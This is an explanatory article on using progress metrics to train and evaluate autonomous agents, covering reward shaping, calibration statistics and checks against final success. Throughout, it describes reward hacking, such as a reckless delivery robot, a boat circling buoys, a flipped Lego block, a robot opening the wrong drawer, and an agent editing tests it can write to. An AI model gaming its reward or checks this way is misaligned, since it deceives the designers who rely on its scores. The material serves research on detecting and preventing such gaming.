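# Using progress metrics both to train and to evaluate autonomous agents

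## What a progress metric is, and what changes when an agent is trained on it

A progress metric scores how far a task has advanced, whether or not the task is finished. Examples include the share of a route that a vehicle has covered, the number of tests that a half-written program passes, and the number of levels that a player has cleared in a game. Researchers use these metrics to evaluate autonomous agents, which are systems that observe a situation and act repeatedly until a task ends. They also use them in training, where the learning procedure adjusts the agent to increase the score. Both uses can share the same formula and code, so a metric built for one is often used for the other, even though the two have very different requirements.

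### The terms, in one case

Take a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel one kilometre from a depot to a customer's door within twenty minutes. The robot is the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, here a neural network that takes in camera images and puts out steering and speed. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the depot until the robot arrives, gives up or runs out of time. ("Trajectory" and "episode" are other names for the same thing, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, points out.)

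Final success means that the agent completed the task as its designer intended. In this case, the parcel is at the right door, on time and in one piece. The progress metric is the share of the route covered, so a robot that stops 700 metres into a one-kilometre route scores 0.7. The metric is an imperfect proxy for final success because it does not measure what happens to the parcel.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and their sum over a rollout is the return. If the robot receives a reward of 0.1 for every new hundred metres of route, a rollout that ends at 700 metres has a return of 0.7. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of its original value. Training runs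 the policy many times and adjusts the network so that the actions in high-return rollouts become more likely. A reward computed from a progress metric is a progress reward. The simpler alternative is an outcome-only reward, which here would be 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise.

### Why designers want one score for both uses

The traditional advice in reinforcement learning is to reward only what the designer wants. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The advice is hard to follow on long tasks because an untrained or half-trained agent almost never reaches the end, and repeated failures provide very little information to learn from.

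Evaluators face the problem when they compare two policies. Suppose one version of the robot delivers the parcel in 1% of its rollouts and an improved version in 2%, and the evaluator runs each a hundred times. The weaker version has about a 37% chance of failing every time, and the better one about 13%. The evaluator will therefore often see no difference, or see the wrong version ahead. The failures also don't show whether the robot stopped at the customer's gate or never left the depot. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticizes pass/fail grading for the same limitation in computer tasks that agents work on for up to three hours. A final verdict shows whether the agent finished, but not whether it kept advancing, stalled, or overwrote correct work. The benchmark therefore gives partial credit and runs its grader every thirty minutes while the agent works.

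Failures that all look alike are a bigger problem for training than for evaluation, because they give the learner nothing to improve on. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for group-relative training, a common way to train agents built on language models. The method runs the policy several times on the same task and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Rollouts above the average become more likely and rollouts below it less likely. If the policy succeeds with probability *p* and the group has *G* rollouts, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a group of eight, that probability is 66% when *p* is 5% and 92% when *p* is 1%. Under an outcome-only reward, every rollout in such a group gets zero, which is also the group's average, so the policy doesn't change.

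A single success in the group does not separate the failures from one another. The average is then 1/8, so the success is 0.875 above it and each of the seven failures is 0.125 below it. The method rescales these differences, but the failures stay equal. The robot that stopped ten metres from the door therefore gets the same correction as the robot that drove into the depot wall.

If eight failed rollouts are scored by the share of the route they covered, the scores might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.375, with the best rollout 0.525 above it and the two worst 0.275 below. These differences give training a direction in which to change the policy, even though no parcel was delivered. An evaluator can also compare the average and spread of the scores with another policy's. A designer who has built the metric for one of these purposes therefore has an obvious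 reason to reuse it for the other.

In both cases, "close" means only close on the metric. A robot that has covered 0.9 of its route but faces a locked gate may be further from completing its delivery than a robot at 0.5 with an open road ahead.

### Measuring with a metric and optimising it

The missing parcel shows how the two uses differ. Suppose the robot can drive in two ways. If it drives carefully, it keeps the parcel and covers 0.8 of the route on average before time runs out. If it takes every kerb at full speed, it covers the whole route but loses the parcel on the way. A reckless rollout scores 1.0 on the metric, but the designer would give it 0 because the parcel is gone.

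Let an evaluator measure a policy that drives recklessly in 2 rollouts out of 100. The average score comes out at 0.804, where it ought to be 0.784. In general the error in the average is

error = *q* × *d*,

where *q* is the share of rollouts in which the flaw comes into play and *d* is the undeserved credit in each of them. Here *q* is 0.02 and *d* is 1.0. An error of that size is a nuisance, and few decisions would turn on it. (It need not be small in every evaluation. If reckless driving is common from the start, or much commoner in one of two policies under comparison, the metric will mislead even an evaluator who trains nothing.)

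Now the same score becomes the reward. Reckless rollouts earn 1.0 and careful ones about 0.8, so the reckless ones score above average and training makes them more likely. Over successive rounds, *q* climbs from 0.02 towards 1 while *d* stays at 1.0. By the end, the metric is 1.0 and no customer has received a parcel. The formula, code and sensors have not changed. In the evaluation, *q* came from a policy that was developed without regard to the metric, but training on the metric raises *q*.

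This outcome depends on two conditions. The policy has to drive recklessly at least occasionally during training, because training can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in rollouts. Reckless driving also has to earn more reward than the best legitimate driving the policy can manage at that point. A flaw in the reward that meets only one of these conditions may do no harm for a long time, but whether it meets both can depend on the learner. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up nearer to what the designer wanted. A metric that worked well as the reward for one agent is therefore not guaranteed to work for a more capable one.

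In one real case, the designers of a Lego-stacking task wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. This is a sensible way to score genuine attempts at stacking, since a block resting on another has its bottom face one block up. But the trained agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face off the table without using the blue block. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements seem obvious after the flip, but a designer could easily leave them out beforehand.

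Reward hacking, or gaming the metric, means raising the reward without accomplishing the intended task. Progress rewards often lead to it. In one racing game, for example, a boat kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. However, potential-based shaping, which is one way to reward progress, doesn't change which policy is best.

The general warning is Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart himself argued that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. The robot is a fairly good example. Among robots that all drive carefully, the ones that cover more of the route also deliver more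 parcels. But that regularity held among behaviours that nobody had yet pushed towards the metric, and training produces behaviours outside that set.

The law, taken literally, is too sweeping a description of training. If a robot that starts out driving into the depot wall is rewarded for route covered, it will first learn to find the road, and for a while deliveries will probably rise along with the metric. The metric will keep rising even after deliveries stop rising, so someone has to count the delivered parcels to find out when that happens.

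Choosing between trained policies can also optimise for a metric, even if none of them was trained on it. A designer might train ten policies on some other reward, measure the share of the route each one covers, and keep the best. If one of them covers more of the route by being reckless, it wins. Choosing among ten policies has a far weaker effect than thousands of rounds of training, but it favours the same behaviour, and the winner's score on that metric is no longer unbiased. A held-out evaluation, meaning a test whose tasks, measure or scoring code were not used in training, must therefore also not have been used to choose between the trained models.

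### Three ways a reward and a test can be related

"Tested on the training metric" can describe quite different experiments. How much we can learn from the test score depends on whether the test uses the same measure as the reward and whether it uses the same tasks as training.

| Relation | Reward in training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure, same tasks | Share of route covered, on the streets of one town | Share of route covered, on the same streets |
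| Same measure, different tasks | Share of route covered, on the streets of one town | Share of route covered, in a town absent from training |
| Different measures | Share of route covered, on the streets of one town | Parcels that reach the right door, in either town |

When an agent is tested with the same measure and tasks used in training, the test shows how far training raised the score. Sometimes this is all a researcher wants to know. When researchers train agents on Atari games to compare learning algorithms, the objective is to solve a hard task as specified, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that for this purpose it does not matter whether an agent used a loophole. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants parcels delivered, but the score does not show whether the robot used a loophole, or whether it learned to drive or only memorised the town.

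Testing on different tasks shows whether a policy has only memorised its training streets, because such a policy will get lost in the new town and its score will drop. The test doesn't reveal the lost parcels, however. Taking kerbs at full speed covers the route equally well in both towns, so the reckless policy scores 1.0 in each. An evaluator could easily read this as proof of a general skill, and it is, but the skill is covering the route.

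Current work on language-model agents uses similar set-ups. *ProCredit* (2026), a training method, runs the acceptance checks that decide whether a task is complete on intermediate states as well, so that the agent earns credit as it completes more of the task. The evaluation uses tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications, and includes applications that never appeared in training, which makes it a fair test of whether the training carries over. But if the checks had a systematic blind spot, completion rates based on the same kind of checks would share it.

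A measure not used in training can expose the blind spot directly. If evaluators count delivered parcels, the reckless robot scores zero on the first day of testing. The count is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the training metric. If the robot reports a delivery whenever it arrives at the door, the count has the same flaw as that metric. Counting parcels only on the training streets also doesn't test whether the robot has memorised those streets, so the most informative test changes both the measure and the tasks.

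The measures used for training and evaluation can also differ only in part. *VH-GPO* (2026), another training method, reverses the usual arrangement in its experiments by basing the task reward only on the outcome and giving partial credit in the test. One of its environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase between 0 and 1. Training gives a reward of 10 for a purchase with a perfect score and nothing for any other purchase, and subtracts 0.1 for each badly formatted action. The evaluation reports the average score and the share of perfect purchases. The task reward and both reported figures are based on the same shop score, so if the shop wrongly gave full marks to an unsuitable product, the mistake would appear in all three.

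How much the training and test tasks differ is also a matter of degree. Hu and colleagues train on tasks they generated themselves, with a reward that combines passing and partial progress, and then test on benchmarks that other groups wrote. They built their training tasks to cover the computing and mathematics domains of one of these benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam. They did not target another, Terminal-Bench, when building the training set, so a gain there is stronger evidence that what the agent learned carries over to work its designers did not plan for.

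## Choosing a progress metric and checking it against final success

The share of the route covered is an obvious progress metric for a delivery robot, since a route has a length. Most tasks have several possible metrics, which differ in how much work they take to build and in which failures they count as progress.

### The common kinds of metric

Distance to a goal is usually the easiest metric to compute for anything that moves. The designer can update it at every step from the position of the agent or the object it handles, but must choose which distance to use. A delivery robot in an alley behind the customer's house may be five metres from the door in a straight line and 400 metres from it by road. On straight-line distance, it scores better than a robot 200 metres away on the right street. Distance along the drivable route removes this error but requires an accurate map. Distance also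 doesn't register progress while the thing being measured is still. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A designer could score the opening in millimetres, but the score would stay at zero until the gripper had hold of the drawer, and getting hold of it may well be the hardest part.

Ordering a product online has no such distance, so designers break the task into milestones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 synthetic websites to train and test a small web agent. One task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. A program reads the site's database and session records to see whether the agent has opened the product's page, whether the price meets the limit, whether the right item is in the cart, whether the checkout form is valid and whether the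 order has gone through. Each check φ returns 0 or 1 and has a weight *w*, and the score is

progress = (*w*₁φ₁ + … + *w*ₙφₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

With equal weights, an agent that gets as far as the cart scores 3/5 = 0.6.

Hu and colleagues estimate that writing one long benchmark task by hand takes weeks of expert effort. They avoid most of this work by using programs that generate each task together with a hidden correct answer for checking every stage. Once such a program exists, generating and grading a new task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time.

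Milestones can mislead when they cover only one route to the goal, because an agent that takes another valid route gets no credit. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 computer tasks with about 27 checkpoints each, scores its checkpoints from the computer's final state and allows agents to work in any order. According to Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), the strongest agent completed 20.6% of these tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%. Roughly 34 of its 55 points therefore came from unfinished tasks, where the score depends heavily on which checkpoints the designers chose and how they weighted them.

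The environment can also be faulty. On one of the generated shopping sites, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart record, so no agent could reach the add-to-cart milestone. Zhang and colleagues searched for a workable sequence of actions for each task and found one for only 48.6% of tasks before repairs, compared with 94.8% afterward.

For programming work, the share of tests passed takes almost no extra effort to measure, because the tests usually exist already. But the number of tests varies between tasks, and an agent can pass many of them without finishing the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, trained an agent on command-line tasks with a score equal to the number of checks passed, divided by a number typical for that family of tasks. They then audited 4,352 rollouts and found that failed rollouts had received 50.09% of all the reward. That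 share alone does not show a flaw in the score, since partial credit is meant to reward failed attempts and most attempts at hard tasks fail. It is more worrying that 158 failed rollouts scored 1 or higher. A larger divisor would have lowered those scores, but it would not have helped with the 48 rollouts that passed every scenario check that ran and still failed the final gate.

Hu and colleagues object that the share of tests passed measures only what the final tests check and does not reflect lost work. The second objection is fair when the tests run only once, at the end. If they run throughout the rollout, the share falls when the agent breaks working code that a test covers.

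Some environments, such as games, come with a built-in score. Researchers don't have to create it, and they can't have tailored it to a favourite method. But someone designed it for another purpose, usually to entertain players. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player can raise the score by collecting gold without getting any closer to winning.

Having a language model judge progress is the most flexible option, and often the only one when the result is a written report or a screenful of changes. The designer writes a prompt describing the task and asks the model how much of it is complete. Every score requires a model call, which adds up over thousands of rollouts, and the judge can assess only the evidence it receives. For example, a judge that sees only the order confirmation on a web page could miss a wrong address in the database. Models that estimate a robot's progress from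 video have the same limitation.

### What a metric needs before it can serve as reward

Because training can make a rare flaw common, a reward has to meet stricter conditions than a metric used only for evaluation.

An agent that changes nothing should score zero. Suppose 60 of a program's 100 tests pass before the agent starts. If the score is the share of tests that pass, an idle agent scores 0.60, while one that fixes five failing tests and breaks ten passing ones scores 0.55. A designer can instead count only the 40 tests that fail at the start, and give credit only if the other 60 still pass. An idle agent then scores zero, and only real repairs score higher. Before admitting a training task, Hu and colleagues similarly check that an empty output and a copy of the input both score zero.

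Full marks should require final success. A list of milestones doesn't guarantee this, because even if every milestone is necessary, an agent can reach them all and still fail. In Hu and colleagues' metric, progress equals 1 if and only if the strict final check accepts the work. Yang and colleagues changed their reward to one point for final success plus a bonus of less than one point for passed checks, so every failure scores less than 1 and every success at least 1. When they rescored the same rollouts, the failures' share of the reward fell from 50.09% to 28.72%.

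A stricter option is to give partial credit only to outputs that meet every hard requirement. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that Snorkel AI describes, gives zero to any output that misses such a requirement, for example a required file, and scores the rest with a weighted rubric. Used as a reward, this prevents an agent from earning credit for unusable work. But it also gives an excellent report with the wrong file name the same zero as no report at all, which brings back the problem that partial credit was meant to solve.

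The score should fall when the agent destroys finished work. It will if the scoring program checks the current state of the task rather than a list of past achievements. If a shopping agent puts a computer mouse in its cart and later empties the cart, a list of past achievements still includes that milestone. Legitimate work can also lower the score temporarily. A programmer who removes a module to replace it will break tests, and the score will recover only when the replacement works.

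A step should not score higher than any of its prerequisites. Hu and colleagues enforce this by taking the lowest score among each milestone and all its direct and indirect prerequisites. For example, an agent might have to load sales files, clean the records, compute monthly totals and write a summary, with each step depending on the one before. Suppose it loads everything but cleans only half the records correctly, then computes totals that are consistent with those records. A check of the totals alone would give full marks, but under this rule the totals can score no higher than the cleaning step.

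| Milestone | Weight | Raw score | Gated score | Ungated credit | Gated credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load files | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clean records | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Compute totals | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Write summary | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The rule makes a larger difference for an agent that skips the early steps. If the agent invents a consistent set of totals without loading any files, it scores 0.30 without the rule and 0 with it.

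Gating also magnifies scoring mistakes. If the check on cleaned records wrongly returns 0, the ungated total in the table falls from 0.65 to 0.50, but the gated total falls from 0.50 to 0.20. A wrong entry in the list of prerequisites has a similar effect. Gated scores also tend to cluster, because several milestones depend on the same one. When Hu and colleagues graded 192 rollouts of a data-warehouse task, the rollouts ended on a few plateaus, at 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1. Two rollouts on the same plateau give the learner the same signal, even if one has done more work.

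Finally, the agent must not have access to the scoring code. An agent with a command line and write access to the tests can pass them by editing them. Hu and colleagues keep all grading code out of the agent's files. They also write the progress scorer and the final check as separate programs with no shared code, so that a bug in one does not carry over to the other. In the web environments, the agent sees only the page and the instruction. However, even an agent that never reads the scorer can learn which behaviour scores well, because it receives the scores throughout training.

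### Comparing progress with success

A metric can meet all these conditions in theory and still score bad rollouts above good ones. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running partly trained agents on websites held out of training and recording each rollout's final progress score and whether it succeeded. Partly trained agents suit this test because they produce a mix of successes, near misses and early failures, whereas an untrained agent would fail early almost every time.

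The comparison covers three rewards. The state-based reward is the weighted set of database checks. The surface reward gives credit for visible activity, such as clicks and form edits. For the model-judged reward, a language model estimates from the rendered pages how much of the task is complete. Four statistics measure how well each reward agrees with final success.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a metric that scores every success above every failure has an AUROC of 1. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and three failures score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

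AUROC is worth computing separately for each task, because group-relative training compares only rollouts of the same task. A pooled figure can be high merely because easy tasks produce high scores and hard tasks produce low ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports AUROC for each group, testing a reward model (a network trained to score answers) against a program that verifies the answers. The median was 0.92 and the mean was 0.79. About 80% of the groups were above 0.7, and in the rest the reward model separated correct from incorrect answers weakly at best.

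Spearman's rank correlation replaces two sets of values with their ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree, from −1 to 1. When one set is a yes-or-no outcome, all the successes tie, so even a metric that separates successes from failures perfectly reaches only about 0.87 when half the rollouts succeed, and 0.52 when a tenth do. If no two progress scores tie, Spearman's correlation can also be calculated from AUROC and the success rate, so it adds no information to them. It is more useful for comparing two graded quantities. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark that grades agents every thirty minutes, reports a correlation of 0.74 between pass rates and average partial-credit scores, so the two measures can rank the same models differently.

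Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from observed success rates. The evaluator sorts rollouts into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of rollouts in its bin. If ten rollouts each score 0.9 and five succeed, the gap is 0.4. If another ten each score 0.1 and none succeed, the gap is 0.1, and the error over both bins is 0.25.

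A progress metric can have a low calibration error without being informative. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall success rate is trivially reliable but carries no information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a language-model agent learned to state its confidence. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, against a success rate of 0.057 per step, so much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Its AUROC on early steps also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which is better evidence that it could tell promising steps from hopeless ones.

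The high-progress failure rate is the share of rollouts scoring above 0.8 that nevertheless fail:

high-progress failure rate = Pr(failure | progress > 0.8).

If 50 rollouts score above 0.8 and ten of them fail, the rate is 20%. This is probably the most important of the four numbers for training, because training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The rate also depends on the agent, and if the agent never succeeds, it is 100% as soon as one rollout scores above 0.8. A fair comparison between metrics therefore has to use the same rollouts.

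The state-based reward agreed with success much better than the other two, with higher AUROC and rank correlation and lower calibration error. Runs with a progress score of 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time, success rose almost steadily from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest, and high-progress failures were much rarer. The surface reward was far too high because agents collected it by clicking, typing and moving between pages while the database conditions remained unmet. The language-model judge did better than the surface reward but scored runs too highly when a page looked right and a hidden field was wrong.

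Some of this advantage arises because Zhang and colleagues derived the state-based checks from the same completion condition that decides success, so any gap in that condition affects both. In the training runs, adding the state-based progress reward raised success on held-out synthetic sites from 42.6% to 58.7%. No run used the surface reward or the judge, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training on either would have had.

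The 70% figure implies that many successful rollouts must have ended with some milestones unmet, as could happen if placing an order empties the cart. If every milestone had to hold at the end of a successful rollout, a final score of 0.7 would mean certain failure. When a metric equals 1 exactly when the task succeeds, its final scores separate successes from failures by construction, so comparing them with task success can't show whether the metric is any good. To test such a metric, the designer has to either compare scores from earlier in each rollout, say halfway through, with the eventual result, or compare final scores with an independent judgement of success.

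High-progress failures are ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues classify them as a mismatch between reward and task, unless a broken site or an invalid database update explains the failure. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* treats runs that score between 0.75 and 0.95 as near misses that made real progress. Either reading can be right, and the rate of these failures isn't enough to tell which. Someone has to read the rollouts to see whether the agent left out a last step or did the wrong task well.

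### Why agreement before training is not enough

The drawer experiment shows what can happen when nobody makes that distinction. The reward came from Robometer, a published model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a rollout. Its AUROC was 0.850 on rollouts from the initial policy. Training on this reward then raised the success rate, initially 17.2%, by 10.2 percentage points. These two results would have satisfied a designer who checked nothing else, but Luo and colleagues also counted the failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one. These failures, initially 14.1% of rollouts, rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

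The overall AUROC hid the problem because it averages over all kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer rollouts made up about 17% of the initial failures, and Robometer could hardly tell them from successes, with an AUROC of 0.539. In most of the other failures the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. Their AUROC works out at about 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

After training, wrong-drawer rollouts made up about 34% of failures. This shift alone would have lowered the overall AUROC to about 0.79, even if both separate AUROCs had stayed the same. How well a reward agrees with success depends on the rollouts used to measure it, and training changes those rollouts.

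Luo and colleagues explain that, under light training, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average of the rollouts it can replace. This is because, when training penalizes departures from the initial policy, the ideal result multiplies each rollout's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales, where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes but still far above the overall average, so both became more frequent.

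This gives a better check before training. The designer collects one set of rollouts from the initial policy, labels them by outcome, including plausible ways of doing the wrong thing, and compares the average reward for each outcome. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Its prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of those predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube lay nearby. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where the check had predicted a problem, and disappeared in the two where it had predicted none.

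Nine studies on two simulated tasks are limited evidence for the method. It also requires somebody to think of the wrong outcome beforehand, and that outcome has to occur in the initial rollouts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole policy creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed. If a failure first appears halfway through training, there is no average score for it to compare at the start.

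## Turning a progress metric into a reward

A progress metric measures how far along an agent is, such as 0.7 of the route. To turn it into a reward, the designer must also decide what earns points, such as touching a milestone, getting further than before, or ending up far along. Depending on this choice, the same metric can teach an agent to finish a race or to circle a buoy indefinitely. Any progress reward also lets the agent earn points without succeeding, which it may learn to exploit, so it makes sense to check first whether rewarding only the outcome would be enough.

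### Whether the task needs a progress reward

Under an outcome-only reward, group-relative training learns nothing from a group whose *G* rollouts all fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*G* at a success rate of *p*. Adding the groups in which they all succeed, which are just as uninformative, gives

uninformative share = (1 − *p*)^*G* + *p*^*G*.

On hard tasks the second term is negligible, and the first gives these shares:

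| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The designer should estimate the success rate separately for each task, because an average across tasks understates how often every attempt in a group fails. If the policy solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 5%. If every task had that 5% rate, 66% of groups of eight attempts would fail completely, but the actual figure is 72%.

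At a success rate of 20%, the simplest remedy is to discard the uninformative groups and sample new ones. The number of rollouts this requires rises quickly as tasks get harder. Getting one useful group of eight takes about three attempts, or 24 rollouts, at a success rate of 5%, and about 13 attempts, or 104 rollouts, at 1%. Larger groups don't solve this. At 1%, roughly half the groups of 64 are useful, so each useful one takes about 135 rollouts. Hu and colleagues also point out that on long tasks, uninformative groups are most common at the start of training, when the policy is weakest and most needs a signal. Discarding them also shifts training towards tasks that the policy already solves occasionally.

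Another remedy is to begin with easier tasks and add harder ones as the policy improves. The designer can also start rollouts partway through an expert's solution. If a task has four stages and the policy completes each one 40% of the time, it completes all four in 2.6% of rollouts, so 81% of groups of eight are uninformative. If rollouts start after the expert has completed the first three stages, the success rate is 40% and fewer than 2% of groups are uninformative. Once the policy has learned the last stage, the designer moves the start back one stage. This method requires an expert solution for each task, and the agent practises from positions it might never reach by itself.

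All of these remedies have the considerable advantage that the agent still earns reward only for success. If they are enough, the designer can keep the progress metric for evaluation alone. They do not work when a task has no easier version and no expert solution, or when successes are so rare that sampling more rollouts takes too much compute.

Training methods that don't use groups have a milder form of the same problem. Many of them train a second network to predict the return and then reinforce actions that do better than predicted. When almost every return is zero, the second network predicts nearly zero everywhere, and the policy hardly changes.

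### Points for every checkpoint

A simple boat race shows how much depends on the way a progress metric is converted into a reward. The marked course takes 20 steps, with buoys at steps 5, 10 and 15, and crossing the line at step 20 earns 10 points. The discount γ is 0.99 per step. The boat can also reach the line in 10 steps through a side channel with no buoys. It can stop at the third buoy, which ends the rollout, or turn back after the first buoy and pass it again every five steps, forever. The designer wants the boat to finish as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it takes the channel.

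There are at least four ways to use the buoys as a progress reward. The designer can give a point each time the boat passes one, reward changes in the number of buoys behind the boat, give a point only for a buoy the boat has not passed before, or reward the number of buoys behind the boat once, when the rollout ends. The table gives the discounted return for each.

| What earns points | Marked course | Side channel | Stop at third buoy | Circle first buoy |
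|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish only | 8.2 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish, and every pass of a buoy | 10.9 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 19.4 |
| Finish, and changes in buoys behind | 8.2 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish, and each buoy's first pass | 10.9 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Finish, and buoys behind at the end | 10.6 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 0 |

With a point for every pass, the returns for finishing and for circling are

finishing = γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + 10γ²⁰ = 10.9,

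circling = γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵) = 19.4.

The best policy under this reward therefore never finishes the race. Krakovna and colleagues give the same explanation for why the boat in the real game kept circling to hit targets. The points for targets were supposed to guide the agent to the finish, but they changed which policy was best.

A larger reward for finishing would help, but it has to exceed 1 / (1 − γ⁵), which is 20.4 at γ = 0.99 and about 200 at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount factor can therefore bring the circling back even if the reward stays the same.

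A time limit stops the boat from circling forever but doesn't remove the incentive to circle. With a limit of 25 steps, the boat has time for one extra lap before finishing, and that lap raises its return from 10.9 to 11.3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns of this problem in tasks that end or have a time limit, because bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly favour longer rollouts and later finishes.

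Rewarding the agent at every step for the metric's current level is even worse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison for humanoid robots, distinguishes rewards for the current level from rewards for improvement. If the boat earned one point per step for each buoy behind it, it would get 272 points for idling just past the third buoy and 34 for following the marked course to the finish.

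### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*).

Randløv's *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998) describes the balancing part of the task. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the tilt's speed and acceleration, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was seven metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Balancing therefore didn't require a progress reward, probably because even an untrained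 agent's rides differ in length, and a longer ride delays the penalty.

Riding to a distant goal is harder, because an agent that wanders at random hardly ever reaches it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, and at first they didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A rough calculation shows why, assuming the reward was proportional to the metres gained. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away. It earns reward for the 40 metres gained and gets no penalty for moving away. A straight ride to a goal *D* metres away earns reward for *D* metres and then ends. The circling bicycle earns the same reward after riding about 3.1 × *D* metres, and it can keep circling to earn more.

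Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of positions and a goal at one end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each step gives −1, and a step towards the goal gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. If a step away from the goal also gives an extra −3, the two steps total 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no extra rewards.

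### Rewarding changes in a potential

The slides explain a theorem that generalizes this repair. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to guide a learner, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to every state *s* the agent can be in. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

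*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

A progress metric that depends only on the current state can serve as Φ. In the race, Φ is the number of buoys behind the boat, so it falls from 1 to 0 when the boat turns back past the first buoy.

To see what the extra rewards add up to, multiply each one by its discount:

step 1: γ × (γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) = γ²Φ(*s*₁) − γΦ(*s*₀)

step 2: γ² × (γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) = γ³Φ(*s*₂) − γ²Φ(*s*₁)

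step 3: γ³ × (γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)) = γ⁴Φ(*s*₃) − γ³Φ(*s*₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next. After *T* steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γ^(*T*+1) Φ(last state) − γΦ(first state).

(Textbooks usually leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides everything by γ and changes nothing else.)

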